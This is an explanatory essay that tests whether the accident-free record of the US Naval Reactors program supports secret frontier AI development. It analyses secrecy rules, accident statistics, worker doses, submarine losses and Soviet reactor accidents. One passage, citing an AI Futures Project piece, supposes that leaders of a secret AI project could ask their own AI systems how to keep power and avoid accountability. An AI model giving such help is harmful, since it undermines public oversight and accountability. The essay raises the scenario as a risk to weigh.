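# Naval Reactors and classified AI: what a secret program's safety record shows

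## The program and the argument made from it

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for the nuclear power plants of the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one admiral runs it. Hyman G. Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, founded it in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. The name also refers to the whole program the office directs, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which includes laboratories, shipyards, suppliers, schools and the reactors.

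Naval Reactors has kept its reactor designs secret since it began, and it reports no reactor accident. A reactor accident here is an event that damages a reactor core or releases its radioactive contents, though the program words its claim slightly differently. Some people who think about artificial intelligence expect the US government to put the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) under state secrecy rules. A common objection is that secrecy makes a dangerous technology more dangerous, and the Navy's reactors look like a counterexample.

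### How the reactor drives the ship

US naval plants use pressurized-water reactors. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and give off heat. Pumps push water past the core in a sealed loop, under enough pressure that the water does not boil. The hot water then runs through a steam generator, where its heat crosses a watertight boundary into a second loop at lower pressure. The water in the second loop boils, and the steam spins turbines that turn the propellers and make the ship's electricity. The steam then condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generator. No step needs air, so the main limit on a submerged patrol is how much food the submarine can carry (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

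Operators stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods into the core. A rapid insertion is called a scram. The fuel keeps producing heat afterward because splitting uranium leaves behind lighter radioactive atoms, called fission products, whose decay the rods cannot stop. This decay produces roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power in the first moments after shutdown, and about 1 percent a few hours later. A plant that had been making 100 megawatts of heat would still make six or seven megawatts just after shutdown. If water stops carrying the heat away, the fuel can melt. In 1979, much of the core melted at Three Mile Island, a commercial plant in Pennsylvania, after the reactor had already shut down. A ship's crew therefore has to keep the core cool through any fire, flood or electrical fault, while depending on the same plant for propulsion, fresh water and breathable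 air.

### From Oak Ridge to 97 reactors

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, and several other officers and civilians to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a site of the wartime atomic bomb project, to learn reactor technology. That year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control of the technology to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Building a nuclear submarine would require both the Navy and the AEC, and neither was eager to do it.

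Rickover responded by taking a post in both the Navy and the AEC. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) describes how he did it. He drafted a letter in favor of a nuclear submarine, which the chief of naval operations, Chester Nimitz, signed in December 1947. In August 1948, at Rickover's urging, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch and put him in charge. The AEC responded by creating a Division of Reactor Development, and the Navy ordered Rickover to report there as well. By August 1949 he held both posts and had a signed requirement for the submarine. In *Rickover's Lessons*, Charles Yang, who runs an industrial-policy think tank, explains how Rickover used the two posts: if the AEC refused something, he could reply that the Navy considered it a priority, and vice versa. Yang calls this a bureaucratic innovation. People now credit the arrangement with keeping the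 program accountable, but it began as a way to get past refusals.

The engineering moved quickly. Rickover had two reactor types developed side by side, one cooled by pressurized water and the other by liquid metal. He also had a prototype built, a full working reactor plant on land, inside a mock submarine hull. The sailors who would later crew the first boat, USS Nautilus, operated it. Nautilus got under way on nuclear power on January 17, 1955. A second submarine, Seawolf, went to sea with the liquid-metal plant in 1957, and after that experience the Navy chose pressurized water for every later ship.

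As of December 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program operated 97 reactors, and the fleet had 66 nuclear submarines and 11 nuclear aircraft carriers. The program counts more than 158,000 people trained or in training and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Its 2025 figure for distance traveled on nuclear power was 177 million miles; the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the total above 179 million.

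### What the secrecy covers

Two legal categories account for most of what the program withholds. Restricted Data, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act, covers information about nuclear weapons, the production of materials that sustain a chain reaction, and the use of those materials to make energy. Information falls into this category by subject, so a new calculation about a naval fuel element is Restricted Data as soon as an engineer writes it down, without an official having to decide. The government long ago released most civilian reactor technology from the category. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information is a separate label for information about the design, operation and maintenance of naval reactor plants. Some of it is classified, and the Navy also controls who may see the unclassified part.

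Together, the two categories restrict access to the details of the fuel, the design of the plant and the limits within which crews must operate it. An outside engineer would need all three to work out how close a naval reactor comes to damaging its core. Britain is the long-standing exception, since the United States has shared naval reactor technology with the Royal Navy since the late 1950s.

Much about the program is nevertheless public, including the number of reactors, the names of the contractors and the training that operators go through. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) gives the program's request to Congress in detail, including $1,535,563 for a graduate fellowship. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) continues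 a series of environmental reports that the program has published since the 1960s. All three work for the program, and its director approved the report. The program's general report has appeared less regularly. According to an alumni association's catalogue entry for Naval Reactors' *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025), no edition came out from 2021 through 2024.

The official history, *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), shows roughly what could be published and what had to stay secret. Rickover opened all the project's files to Hewlett and Duncan, who were AEC historians, on terms that limited any review of the manuscript to classification and factual accuracy. They could convey the substance of secret records but had to leave out engineering detail. On fleet operations, they also left out issues that historians free of classification rules would have wanted to raise. They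 considered these gaps minor and may well have been right, but a reader without a clearance can't check. Their account also stops in 1962.

The program's existence, cost and claimed results are therefore public, but the technical evidence for those results is mostly secret. The program is much more open than the Manhattan Project was, so anyone who cites Naval Reactors to support a secret AI program should say which kind of secrecy they mean.

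### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument from the precedent runs like this:

1. The program was secret. Its designs, fuel and operating limits have stayed out of public view since the late 1940s.
2. It had no reactor accident.
3. Identifiable features of the organization explain this. The usual candidates are technical authority (the power to set engineering requirements and refuse any departure from them, whatever the cost or schedule), strict selection, training and discipline, and dual accountability, meaning one director who heads the program in two departments and answers to both.
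4. Those features can be built into a classified AI program, that is, frontier AI development under state secrecy rules, by the government or by its contractors.

If all four hold, secrecy is no decisive objection to a classified AI program, provided that its founders copy the right things.

One long-lived secret program with a clean record is enough to refute the claim that secret programs always turn out unsafe, but hardly anyone needs to claim that much. The more plausible worry is that secrecy makes accidents more likely, and a single program can still avoid them through luck, generous funding or a forgiving technology. The argument therefore depends heavily on why the record is clean.

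Explanations for the program's safety record overlap but don't quite match. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program credits strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservatism in design and operation, and individual responsibility. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* largely credits the institution that Rickover left behind, with its technical competence and authority. Clare credits Rickover himself, who gave safety and performance equal weight. None of the three credits secrecy, so the precedent could show at most that the program was safe despite its secrecy.

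There is also some reason to doubt that the features can be identified as clearly as the argument requires. Hewlett and Duncan took on their history partly because they wondered whether Rickover had a "magic formula" that others could use, and their first difficulty was that neither he nor his staff had been able to define it. The reactors themselves may also explain part of the safety record. The program describes them as small, relatively simple and inherently stable, able to handle changes in operation without immediate action by the crew, with fuel that retains its fission products even under battle shock. If the reactor design accounts for most of the safety record, the organization deserves less of the credit, and an AI program would have less to copy.

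A related debate concerns whether engineering practices in general carry over to AI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) In 2021 Achiam argued that AI developers would reach safety by adopting the best practices of other engineering professions, and he thought it a serious mistake to reject them wholesale. The reply's first point is that hardly anyone working on AGI alignment regards writing a specification as the most important job. A naval reactor has a specification, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a frontier model.

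### Why secrecy might make things worse

In open engineering, the people who might catch an error in a safety calculation include competitors, university researchers, regulators, insurers and reporters, most of whom lose nothing if the project turns out to be flawed. Classification limits that group to people with a clearance and a reason to see the document, many of whom work for the program or depend on its budget. The error is then less likely to be found, and the people best placed to find it have more reason to keep quiet. Classification, which hides designs from adversaries, can also hide the error from the people paying for the work.

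The argument implies that errors last longer in a secret program, not that an accident will happen in any particular year. A program with wide safety margins could carry such errors for decades without visible harm. Secrecy also affects the evidence for a clean record, since outsiders depend on the program to tell them when something has gone wrong.

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* adds a worry about power. It imagines leaders of a secret AI project who fear they will be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up control, and who ask their own AI systems how to avoid it. A reactor can't give that kind of help. The author previously thought openness was bad because it would produce an intense race and favor whoever cut corners on safety. That is still a serious argument for secrecy, because a developer that keeps its advances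 secret keeps its lead and can use some of it to slow down and do safety work, though it might not.

### What people have used the precedent for

The most direct application to AI comes from two naval officers who wanted the Navy to move faster. Connor McLemore, a flight officer, and Eric Jimenez, a nuclear submariner, published *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* in War on the Rocks when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was new. They were impressed that Rickover went from a formal requirement to a working submarine in under eight years, starting with no nuclear-trained submariners and no nuclear industry. They proposed a major Navy AI organization under one accountable officer, who would also have powers from outside the Navy, much as Rickover had powers from the AEC. Its project would be an AI-enabled weapon.

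Their proposal does address safety. They want operators who understand the theory of their systems and reject blind trust in algorithms, and they point out that shutting down an AI system, often the safest choice in a confused situation, might not be safest in the middle of a fight. But they treat the safety record mainly as a reason to trust the model, and secrecy plays no part in their argument. They describe that record more strongly than others do, as thousands of reactor-years without "a single radiological incident." Clare writes only that the Navy has never had a "major reactor accident." A small leak of radioactive water would contradict the officers' claim but not Clare's.

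Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, came to Rickover by way of a question about AI companies. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* asks what those companies could learn from high-reliability organizations, the research term for organizations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. One of the original case studies was a nuclear aircraft carrier. Raemon thought Rickover's training methods were worth a closer look, but put question marks next to the claim of zero incidents and doubted how much would transfer. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers repeat roughly the same job and find out quickly when they get it wrong. AI research mostly lacks that repetition and quick feedback. Raemon suspected that the design of new aircraft was a closer parallel, but hadn't found where to read about it. In a later review of the post, Raemon reported having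 come away without a clear model of how high reliability works. Raemon had also spent a couple more months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't putting more emphasis on it, but that effort petered out.

Other recent admirers apply Rickover's example to different problems. Clare wants military innovation to depend on individuals who take responsibility for a result, and Yang draws lessons for rebuilding American industry.

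Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of a secured government AI project. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the core research team to move to a secure site, and he argues that no private company could keep the results from Chinese intelligence. His model is the Manhattan Project, although he would rather not repeat its concealment from Congress. He is not confident that a government project would handle safety competently, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open question. Naval Reactors is the obvious precedent to cite as proof that secrecy and safety can go together, but he never mentions it or Rickover.

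Other proposals draw on different parts of the national security system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) calls for checks on a national project similar to those in the nuclear chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) models the reporting of dangerous AI capabilities on a 1959 system for rushing urgent intelligence to the president.

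No author seems to have published the whole four-premise argument as a defense of secret AI development. Its parts come from different sources. Aschenbrenner and others make the case for secrecy but don't cite the Navy's reactors. Rickover's admirers describe the safety record and its causes. The idea of copying him for AI comes from two officers who want to move quickly and a forum writer who has doubts. The combined argument may still be sound, but no one has tested or repaired its weak points.

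## How to check the safety record

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program makes its main safety claim in its 2025 overview, where it writes that "there has never been a reactor accident, nor any release of radioactivity". The claim about releases covers only those with "an adverse effect on human health" or on the environment. The program then makes a bigger claim, that its "standards and record surpass those of any other national or international nuclear program." The first claim holds up fairly well, but the second is much harder to support, at least for accidents.

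### What the wording covers

The claim would be false without the words about adverse effects, because naval ships routinely release radioactivity. The water that cools the core carries traces of metal that has become radioactive, mainly cobalt-60, and ships discharge a little of this water. In the program's environmental report, Mueller and colleagues put the long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore at less than 0.002 curie in every year since 1971. (The curie is a unit of radioactivity. A household smoke detector contains two or three millionths of a curie.) Farther out, the yearly figure has been 0.4 curie or less since 1973. These figures exclude tritium (under 200 curies a year) and carbon-14 (under 100 curies a year), which are both far less hazardous per curie than cobalt-60.

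These are small amounts, and the Environmental Protection Agency's own harbor surveys agreed with the Navy's. But the near-shore series leaves out the first 16 years after Nautilus went to sea in 1955. The claim also depends on what counts as an adverse effect, which the program judges for itself.

The record on land is more mixed. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the program's laboratory and prototype sites and described contaminated soil there, including places where hazardous substances had spilled. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026), Naval Reactors puts its environmental liabilities at four sites at $6.5 billion. Much of that is the ordinary cost of taking apart old nuclear buildings, and one of the laboratories, Knolls, also did unrelated research for the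 Atomic Energy Commission until 1953. Contaminated soil behind a fence may have harmed nobody, but it would be wrong to take the claim to mean that the program left the environment as it found it.

The phrase "reactor accident" also needs checking, because the sentence doesn't define it. A scram, a failed pump, a leaking valve, an engine-room fire and the loss of a submarine can all happen without a reactor accident, as long as the core stays intact.

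Small changes in wording can weaken or inflate the claim. Williams (2026) gives a newer version in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. He runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, which supports the program on the Energy Department's side. He writes that "no American vessel has ever experienced a reactor accident, nor any radioactive release ..." Because of the comma after "release," the final clause could also apply to "accident," so that he rules out only harmful accidents. He probably didn't mean that. His version also covers only vessels, not the prototypes on land.

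The two naval officers who proposed a Rickover for AI overstated the program's safety record when they said it had never had even a "radiological incident." The program uses that term for its more serious radiological mistakes, and it has had enough of them to run campaigns to reduce their number.

### What zero accidents can prove

Williams gives the latest distance, more than 179 million miles as of July 2026. Miles are a poor measure of exposure to risk, because a reactor can fail at the pier and a prototype never moves. Reactor-years are a better measure, and the program had passed 7,600 of them by December 2024. Adding about 97 a year brings the total to about 7,700.

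How low an accident rate does that establish? Suppose each reactor has the same small chance *r* of an accident in any year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance of getting through one reactor-year safely is 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through *N* of them is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rN*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

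e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*N*.

For *N* = 7,700 reactor-years without an accident, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3/7,700, or about 3.9 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no accidents would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower.

For a fleet of 97 reactors, the bound is about one accident every 26 years, a rate the clean record can't rule out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The Navy would need 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, almost four times what it has, to show from experience alone that it meets that benchmark.

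The calculation also treats a 1950s plant and a current one as equally risky, which they surely aren't. If the early plants were more dangerous, their accident-free years are impressive but are weaker evidence about the reactors at sea now. The program may well have good engineering reasons to believe that its accident rate is far below the bound, but those reasons depend on details of fuel and plant design that outsiders can't see.

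### The civilian comparison

American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, estimated from about 95 operating plants with an average age of a little over 40 years, plus nearly a thousand reactor-years from closed plants. One of these reactors, the second unit at Three Mile Island, had a large core melt in 1979. That makes the civilian rate about 2 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is lower than the Navy's upper bound.

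At the civilian rate of 0.0002 accidents per reactor-year, 7,700 reactor-years would produce an average of 1.54 accidents. So if naval reactors were as likely to melt down as civilian ones, the Navy would still have a 21 percent chance, e^(−1.54), of its present record of no accidents.

Even that overstates the strength of the comparison, because the civilian rate rests on a single accident. If both fleets had the same accident rate, whatever it was, there was a 39 percent chance that the one accident would happen in the civilian fleet, which has about 5,000 of the 12,700 combined reactor-years. The accident is therefore weak evidence that their rates differ. The civilian fleet has also had no core melt since 1979, over some 4,500 reactor-years.

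The result depends on which civilian accidents are counted. In 1966 some fuel melted at Fermi 1, a commercial demonstration plant in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Including that accident doubles the civilian rate and makes the Navy's record look much less like luck. It could fairly be left out, since the Navy's reactors are water-cooled. But the Navy had also tried liquid metal, in Seawolf, and gave it up. Choosing the more forgiving technology early was one of the program's better safety decisions, and a comparison restricted to water-cooled plants leaves out the benefit of that choice.

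Naval reactors are also smaller and spend much of their time at low power. In a fact sheet that the US government gave Japan in 2006, it put the largest naval reactor at less than a fifth of the size of a large commercial one, and average power over a ship's life at less than 15 percent of the maximum. Ships normally shut their reactors down soon after mooring. The mileage figures fit this. Dividing 179 million miles by 7,700 reactor-years gives about 23,000 miles a year, an average speed of under 3 miles an hour. (That understates how far the ships travel, since a carrier has two reactors and prototypes stay put.)

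Low power makes a meltdown less likely because the heat a reactor gives off after an emergency shutdown depends on the power it had been running at. A commercial plant that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat must still remove about 30 megawatts a few hours after shutdown. A naval reactor a fifth of that size, running at 15 percent power, would have less than 1 megawatt to remove, and there is cold seawater outside the hull to absorb it.

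One crude adjustment is to convert reactor-years to the equivalent time at full power. This reduces the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years to at most about 1,150. Commercial plants have averaged around three-quarters of full power over their history, so their 5,000 reactor-years become about 3,750.

| Basis of comparison | Civilian core melts per 10,000 reactor-years | Naval accidents expected at that rate | Chance of a clean naval record |
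|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21% |
| Three Mile Island and Fermi 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5% |
| Three Mile Island only, full-power equivalent | 2.7 | 0.3 | 73% |

The last row probably overcorrects. Plenty of things can go wrong at low power, and naval reactors face hazards that a power station doesn't. Crews change power quickly and often, a collision or flood can disable several systems at once, and the ship has no electrical grid to fall back on. But a reactor designed to take battle damage may well be sturdier than a commercial one. Without the design data, outsiders can't tell how these differences balance.

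For core melts, the statistics don't support the claim that the Navy's record surpasses every other program's, even when the comparison is with US commercial reactors. If the civilian rate is 2 per 10,000 reactor-years, the Navy would need about 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt to show at the same 95 percent standard that its own rate is lower. At 97 reactor-years per year, that would take roughly another 75 years. The record is consistent with the Navy's reactors being anywhere from about as safe as civilian ones to far safer.

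### Worker doses

Radiation doses make a better test, because every monitored worker's dose is measured every year. Doses are measured in rem, a unit for the amount of radiation absorbed, adjusted for the biological harm it does. The average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the federal limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year.

*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that sailors and shipyard workers together received 340 rem in 2025. That is about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. The average dose was 0.009 rem for shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for sailors.

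| Year | Shipyards (rem) | Fleet (rem) | Total (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 18,804 | 3,529 | 22,333 |
| 1980 | 2,402 | 1,494 | 3,896 |
| 2008 | 818 | 669 | 1,487 |
| 2010 | 489 | 213 | 702 |
| 2024 | 176 | 89 | 265 |
| 2025 | 236 | 104 | 340 |

Some of the drop between 2008 and 2010 came from the fleet's switch to a new kind of dosimeter, because technicians subtract natural background radiation from its readings. Total dose had already fallen by 93 percent before then, so the long decline is real. The increase in 2025 followed a rise in the number of ships in overhaul, which is when people work inside the reactor compartment. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) reports a 2025 total of 25.4 rem at the laboratories and prototypes, up from 23.9 the year before.

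The program adopted the 5-rem annual limit in 1967, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't make it binding on civilian plants until 1994. In 1966, the year before the program adopted it, 541 Navy sailors and shipyard workers received more than 5 rem. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

The early years also show why the program's summaries need careful reading. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program writes in its overview that none of its people ever exceeded the federal lifetime limit, or the federal annual limit in effect at the time. This is accurate, but federal rules in the 1960s set a quarterly limit of 3 rem and no separate annual limit. The overview doesn't mention the people who received more than 3 rem in a quarter. Mueller and colleagues count 37 of them in the fleet and shipyards between 1959 and 1967, the highest of whom received 9.7 rem.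 Another 14 were at the laboratories and prototypes, the last of them in 1973.

The Navy has a better record on workers' radiation exposure than civilian plants do. The average commercial worker received about 0.06 rem in 2024, several times the naval figure. The civilian industry also reported 279 overexposures between 1971 and 1992, though none since.

The Navy's advantage is less clear per unit of energy. In 2024 workers received a total of about 52 rem per commercial reactor and about 3 rem per naval reactor, a ratio of 17 to 1. But if the fact sheet for Japan is right, a large commercial reactor produces at least 30 times as much heat over a year as a naval one, so the Navy's workers receive more radiation for the energy produced. Whether the Navy has the "lowest doses" therefore depends on the measure. The higher dose per unit of energy isn't a mark against the Navy, which has to fit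 its pipes into submarines and keep old ships running.

The program's main claim about releases leaves open whether these doses have hurt anyone. Most health studies of submariners and shipyard workers found no link to cancer, though Mueller and colleagues acknowledge one that found a slight increase in leukemia as doses rose. Over seven decades, the fleet and shipyard doses add up to roughly 300,000 rem. Radiation protection agencies generally assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, at about 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem. On that assumption, the doses would cause about 150 deaths among more than 400,000 people. About 80,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra deaths. The assumption is also disputed at doses this low.

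Injury claims are no easier to interpret. The dose report lists 1,902 claims, of which 73 succeeded, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. In 2020 the program found that its data from the Department of Veterans Affairs were incomplete, and the correction added 43 awards to the table. Since 2023 it has left new veterans' claims out of the table because, it says, the awards lack a scientific basis. The department granted 128 claims in 2025, more than the table's total for all years. The Navy is probably right that most of these awards lack a scientific basis, because 89 percent of the claims filed that year involved lifetime doses under 1 rem, and the department can grant a claim without proof of causation. But here too, the program decides which claims to count.

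Low radiation doses among workers are good evidence that the program controls everyday radioactive work well. They are only indirect evidence about the risk of a core melt, because a plant can keep doses near zero for decades and still have a flaw in its emergency cooling.

The program also does well on ordinary workplace safety. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 for US industry generally in 2024. The program's Energy Department sites have had no work-related deaths in 40 years. These figures cover the laboratories and training sites, while other parts of the Navy handle non-nuclear safety in the shipyards and the fleet.

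### Thresher and Scorpion

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, and neither counts as a reactor accident. USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles off Maine. All 129 people aboard died.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Spray would then have shorted out electrical equipment and triggered an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air system and restricted the flow. Bruce Rule, a naval acoustic analyst who studied the underwater recordings, later argued that an electrical failure came first. It stopped the main coolant pumps, which shut down the reactor, and in his account the boat sank without major flooding until the hull collapsed.

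In both accounts, Thresher's reactor shut down when the submarine most needed propulsion. The accounts differ over whether the shutdown started the disaster or resulted from flooding. Either way, the rules for handling a scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, made things worse. Crews had to close the valves that fed steam to the turbines, which conserved heat and protected the reactor, and then work through a restart that took several minutes. In that time, a heavy submarine near its maximum depth and without propulsion can sink deeper than its hull can withstand. Rickover's organization later changed the procedure so that crews could keep using the heat left in the plant and restart much faster. The flooding theory led to SUBSAFE, the Navy's certification program for submarine hulls and seawater piping.

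Thresher is therefore the hardest case for the claim. The reactor may have worked as designed, shutting down and keeping its fuel intact, while the shutdown helped kill everyone aboard. If only damaged cores count as failures, this is a success. If Thresher counted as one fatal failure of a nuclear propulsion plant in 7,700 reactor-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3.9 to about 6.2 per 10,000 reactor-years.

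Secrecy also slowed the argument. Much of the inquiry's record stayed classified until James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for it. The Navy began releasing the documents in 2020, 57 years after the sinking.

USS Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard. The Navy never settled on a cause. The main theories involve a torpedo or an explosion in the ship's battery, and there is no public evidence that the reactor played a part.

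The wrecks provide some of the best outside evidence about the reactors themselves. Survey teams sampled water, sediment and sea life around Thresher several times between 1963 and 1998, and around Scorpion up to 1998. Mueller and colleagues report that none of the samples contained radioactivity from the fuel. The sediment did contain cobalt-60 from both ships' coolant systems, at no more than 2.02 picocuries per gram (a picocurie is a trillionth of a curie), less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity there. Both cooling systems must have broken open, but the fuel apparently stayed intact, even after sinking more than 8,000 feet. The latest survey Mueller and colleagues list is 28 years old, though they expect the fuel's cladding to last for centuries.

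### Leaks, incidents and the critics' counts

In July 2008, workers at Pearl Harbor found a leaking valve on the submarine USS Houston after water from it splashed a sailor's leg. The leak had carried traces of radioactivity into harbors in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The Navy first thought it had lasted for months, then traced it back to June 2006. It estimated that less than half a microcurie was released in port. The program's published claim is that releases into all harbors total at most 0.002 curie (2,000 microcuries) a year, which could still be true if the leak were a thousand times larger than the Navy estimated.

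Houston's leak was harmless by any reasonable standard, but it is less reassuring about the Navy's ability to detect leaks. The ship leaked coolant for two years in amounts small enough that no one noticed, even though the program is famous for its monitoring. The published release figures for those years can only have included what the Navy knew about.

Critics have long argued that the program uses wording that hides such events. David Kaplan, an investigative reporter, made that complaint in the title of a 1983 magazine article, *When Incidents Are Accidents*. In 1989, William Arkin and Joshua Handler published a much larger catalogue, *Naval Accidents 1945–1988*, for Greenpeace and the Institute for Policy Studies. It counts more than 1,200 accidents across the world's major navies, along with nine reactors on the seabed, two of them American. The accident total doesn't measure reactor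 safety, because it includes collisions, groundings and fires on conventional ships as well as nuclear ones.

The Navy replies that incident counts can't measure how safe the program is, and Mueller and colleagues explain why. The program calls anything involving radiation that someone could have done better a "deficiency." The more serious deficiencies become "radiological incidents," which senior headquarters staff and the director review. As performance improved, the program lowered the threshold for incidents to include smaller and smaller mistakes. An event recorded as an incident in 1985 might not have counted as one in 1965, so a rising count could simply mean stricter reporting.

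This is a good argument, and it would apply to any organization that takes reporting seriously. It also means that outsiders have no way to follow the trend. If the program published its incident counts along with each change of definition, they could make the adjustment themselves. (The counts would also depend on honest records, and crews have sometimes falsified their logs.)

The program offers a fixed standard instead. The Energy Department requires a formal accident investigation whenever an event gives someone an external dose of 10 rem or more, and no event in the program's history has done so. One worker came close, with 9.7 rem in a single quarter, although that dose may have built up over several jobs. But as a test of reactor safety, the standard can miss near-accidents, because a crew could come within minutes of melting a core and recover without receiving any extra dose.

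### The strongest claim the evidence supports

It seems very unlikely that the Navy has had a large reactor accident and kept it secret. A badly melted core would leave fission products in the coolant, raise doses among the crew and repair workers, and require an extraordinary repair or the ship's early retirement. Thousands of people would know part of what happened, and outside agencies have checked both the dose records and the harbors.

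Minor fuel damage would be much easier to keep secret. It might show up only as unusual chemistry in a sealed cooling system, or as a defect in fuel already removed from the ship. The program's Expended Core Facility in Idaho examines spent naval fuel for unexpected corrosion, wear and structural defects. An outsider could learn far more about safety margins from decades of these examinations than from the absence of accidents, but the detailed results are secret.

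The strongest claim the public evidence supports is that no US naval reactor has had a large core melt in about 7,700 reactor-years, and that the true rate of such accidents is very probably below 4 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The program has also kept its workers' doses very low for decades. This is an excellent record for reactors that go to sea in warships, but it doesn't establish that they are less likely to melt than civilian reactors or show how often they have come close to melting.

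## Comparison with other secret reactor programs

The Soviet Navy also kept its reactors secret, and its safety record was very poor. Its first nuclear submarine entered service in December 1958, almost four years after Nautilus went to sea, and the Soviet Union later built the largest nuclear fleet in the world. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants for Marine* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) lists ten accidents that damaged or ruined a Soviet submarine's reactor. In five the core lost its cooling, and the other five were criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction started by mistake in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down.

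The comparison with the Soviet fleet is strong enough to show that American naval reactors were safer, while the civilian comparison was not. If the two fleets had the same accident rate and the same number of reactor-years, the chance that all ten accidents would happen in the Soviet fleet would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Even if the Soviet fleet had twice as many reactor-years, the chance would be (2/3)^10, which is under 2 percent.

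The American and Soviet navies both ran secret reactor programs, but their safety records were very different. Three of the Soviet accidents give some idea of how much secrecy contributed to the difference.

### K-19, K-27 and K-431

K-19 was the Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine armed with ballistic missiles. On July 4, 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, the sealed loop that cooled one of its two reactors began losing pressure. In *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, Ølgaard (1996) reconstructed the accident from Russian and Western accounts. The reactor shut down automatically, but decay heat kept warming the fuel, and the emergency cooling system either failed or didn't exist. Some of his sources claim the builders left it out to avoid delaying the submarine. With the fuel at about 800°C, crew members welded together a makeshift cooling system fed by the drinking-water supply.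 They worked in the reactor compartment for five or ten minutes at a time, in gas masks and raincoats. Eight of them died within about three months, and other sources put the eventual toll at 22 or 30.

The probable cause, according to Ølgaard, was a botched first pressure test of the reactor. The gauges had failed, and the pressure had reached about 400 atmospheres, twice what the pipes were built for. The captain in charge didn't report it, so nobody made the repairs.

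Four Russian radiation specialists give a different account in *Медицинские последствия радиационных аварий на атомных подводных лодках СССР* (Ильин, Кочетков and colleagues, 2023). They say the tube that burst led to a pressure gauge, which then read zero although the real pressure was still 150 atmospheres. The officers believed the gauge, and when the crew opened the pressurized loop to fit the makeshift cooling system, radioactive steam escaped. On this account, much of the exposure came from the repair. Ølgaard thinks the high radiation levels show that the fuel was already damaged by then. More than 60 years later, it is still unclear whether these men saved the reactor or died because of a faulty reading.

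K-27 was an experimental submarine with two reactors cooled by liquid lead and bismuth. Steam leaking into the coolant formed oxide particles that could block its flow, so the reactor's designer required regular cleaning. Cleaning was due in May 1968, but the Navy ordered K-27 to take part in an exercise. Its leading officers protested but had to go. On May 24, particles blocked part of one core, damaging about a fifth of its fuel. Hosseini, Amundsen and colleagues (2015), in *Inventory and source term evaluation of the dumped nuclear submarine K-27*, add that the sensor meant to trigger an emergency shutdown was in another part of the core, so the overheating didn't set it off. They warn that their history of the submarine rests partly on unverified articles. Five men died, or nine by a later Russian count.

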